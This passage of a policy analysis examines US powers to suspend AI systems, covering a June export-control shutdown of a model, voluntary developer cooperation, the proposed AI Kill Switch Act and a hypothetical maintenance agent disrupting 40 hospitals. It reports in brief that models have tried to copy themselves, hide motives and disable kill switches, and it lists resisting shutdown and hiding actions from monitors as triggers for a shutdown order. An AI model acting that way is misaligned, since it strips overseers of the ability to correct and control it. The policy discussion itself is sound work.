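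The government would most likely reply that a foreign rival could extract some of Fable 5's abilities by training its own model on huge numbers of Fable 5's answers. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because the export rules don't count a technology as released merely because someone could extract it.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. On June 26 Commerce let selected organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both versions. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of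 the time.

The episode is good evidence that a department can get a model switched off in one evening. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that this kind of letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that step saved time, but it also meant Commerce didn't have to ask which essential services relied on the model.

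The same method would probably fail in the 40-hospital scenario. The hospitals, grid operators and base are all American, so the developer could obey a similar letter by blocking its foreign users and leaving the agent running at all 43 sites. Everyone lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones.

### Relying on developers to cooperate

Without a firm legal power to order an AI system stopped, the government depends mostly on companies agreeing to contain it. The June order's framework for testing models before release is voluntary, and so are the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards. The company proposes that if attackers were using one to devastate power grids or banks, it would start countermeasures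 as soon as it had confirmed how severe the problem was.

There is a good case for relying on developers to cooperate. Their engineers know which part of a system they can switch off without breaking the rest, and a judge or cabinet secretary usually doesn't. The engineers can also act within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 2024 after 78 minutes without a court order, and the developer in the scenario suspends the agent itself by hour 72. Developers have strong reasons to help, since a disaster caused by their product would bring lawsuits, lost customers and probably stricter laws. The prospect of an order may also delay a company from contacting CISA while it consults its lawyers.

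Cooperation works less well when the company disagrees about the danger, as Sacks says happened in June. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary reviews could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of those reviews remain confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

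The agreements may also be less voluntary than they look. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order's process. This threat may encourage companies to cooperate, but its legality is doubtful, and it will work only until a company decides to fight it in court.

### Proposals for a power to suspend a model

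The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Lieu and Moran, would give the government a clearer power to order an AI system stopped. The bill is partly a response to OpenAI's hacking of Hugging Face. A release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), argues that nothing requires developers to keep a working way to intervene, and that in June Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law".

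The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, order a company to suspend one account, cut off users or shut a system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order might affect them. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

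The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. The company offering the system must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which could include a large cloud provider that hosts the model. Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside a test:

- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
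- its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These conditions leave large gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face hack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. The weakness that worried officials in June isn't on the list either.

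The agent in the 40-hospital scenario might not qualify at hour 24. Its changes may not yet have killed ten people or done $100 million in damage, and its developer could argue that the software company wanted it to correct settings. A more sensible rule would let the secretary order a short, narrow pause on good evidence of imminent harm, and require proof of an incident only for a full shutdown.

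Senators have taken other approaches, but only the Lieu and Moran bill clearly gives an official the power to stop a system already running.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Lieu and Moran | Let Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down after a listed incident | In a House committee in late November |
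| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Senator John Kennedy | Require developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism | Senate blocked a fast-track attempt in September |
| Senate draft | Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Let the government block the release of some unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senator Josh Hawley | Require Energy Department tests, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |

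*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies could challenge a decision under the Senate draft in federal court, and that negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would get. Blocking a release wouldn't help in the scenario, because the agent was on sale long before it failed. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (LegisLetter, 2025) describes Hawley's bill as putting the Department of Energy at the centre of federal AI oversight, so Congress also hasn't agreed on which department should hold the power.

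None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Senate talks broke down (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and an attempt to speed up Kennedy's bill failed (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in January. He then becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus as his party takes control of the House, so the idea will probably return even if the bill dies.

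### Abuse, mistakes and models that nobody can recall

A power to shut down AI systems can also be used to punish AI companies. In February and March 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, after a dispute over military uses of its models. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying those actions "slim". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that another court had earlier refused to pause the designation because it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

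Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then publicly celebrated the June export controls. A company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to wonder whether the June letter was retaliation, though none of this proves that it was. Published criteria that apply equally to every developer would reduce the suspicion. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, provided that it came with protection against political favouritism.

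Officials can also make honest mistakes. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the one working attack demonstration in the Amazon report. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is accurate, switching off Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Klare (2026) similarly writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that other companies, including some in China, had capabilities like those of an earlier version of Mythos or soon would.

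A fair process could catch such mistakes, but perhaps not in time. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force during this time. If the secretary issued the order at hour 24 of the scenario, the answer could come as late as hour 192 (24 + 48 + 120), five days after power returned. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order.

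Late review would be tolerable if the order lasted only a short time, but the bill sets no time limit. The 15-day limit on grid security orders would be a good model. The secretary should also have to give reasons for the order. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) shows that four members of Congress, including Lieu, had to write to Commerce in June to ask for its legal authority and technical evidence.

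No order can recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The government could ask cloud providers to find and shut down copies on their servers, but it couldn't shut down a copy on a private machine abroad. A model might also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the kill switch. A shutdown power would therefore be most useful against a hosted product that its owner still controls, such as the maintenance agent.

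### What suspension would cost the 40 hospitals

Suspending a working product also harms the people who depend on it. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. That is hard to believe, since the model had been available for only three days, but a hospital's suppliers could have relied on a maintenance agent for years.

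Suspending the agent at hour 24 of the scenario would protect its other customers, but engineers would then have to restore the old settings by hand. If each site takes a team six hours, including travel, and the software company has six teams, the 43 sites would take 43 hours (43 × 6 ÷ 6), ending at about hour 67. If the agent could safely reverse its own changes, the work might be done by breakfast on Wednesday. The difference matters most at the two hospitals that have neither grid power nor working generators.

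But the agent made the original mistake, and an intruder may control it. Leaving it running could endanger as many additional hospitals as it helped. Officials can't reliably estimate that risk, so they would have no sound basis for choosing between suspending the agent fully and not suspending it at all.

A narrower step would avoid much of the dilemma. The developer could immediately remove the agent's permission to change anything for any customer, but let it read its logs and list the old settings. Engineers could check the list against a backup and test the settings at one hospital. They could then restore the other hospitals remotely with ordinary software, starting where patients were in most danger. This would be slower than letting the agent do the work, but probably much faster than visiting every site. The plan depends on the company having a backup and engineers who still know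 how to use it.

The Kill Switch Act could allow such a step, because an order could suspend a single account or pattern of use. The bill also requires the secretary to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rules. An emergency order need only be proportionate to the incident. Congress should extend the requirement to emergency orders, which it could easily do.

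Shutting down the underlying model would be far more damaging. Other companies may have built pharmacy, scheduling or grid software on it, and all of that software could stop working during a blackout. In June, the first critical infrastructure organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 waited two weeks. Hospitals would need an exemption within an hour or so, which is realistic only if officials write it beforehand.

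### Who should weigh the costs

Under the existing plans, CISA would try to contain the system while the health department, as lead agency, judged how much disruption hospitals could bear. For now, the two agencies could only agree on what to ask the developer to do. If the Kill Switch Act passed, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to stop the system, so it would be much more important than it is now to have a written agreement giving health and energy officials a short time to object.

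A White House chair could hear from CISA, the hospitals and the grid operators in one meeting, then ask the President to direct whichever secretary has the power to act. This arrangement suits decisions in which protecting one group means delaying help to another. It would also expose the decision to more political pressure, so the secretary should still have to sign the order and give reasons that a court could review.

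A permanent AI office would be best at preparing for a suspension. Its staff could learn which products run on which models, agree with each developer on the narrowest way to suspend a product, and practise doing it. They should recommend a suspension rather than order one, because they would know much more about the agent than about operating theatres. The office could do most of this work even if Congress never passed a shutdown law, and a developer that had practised suspending its agent would probably agree to do it more quickly in an emergency.
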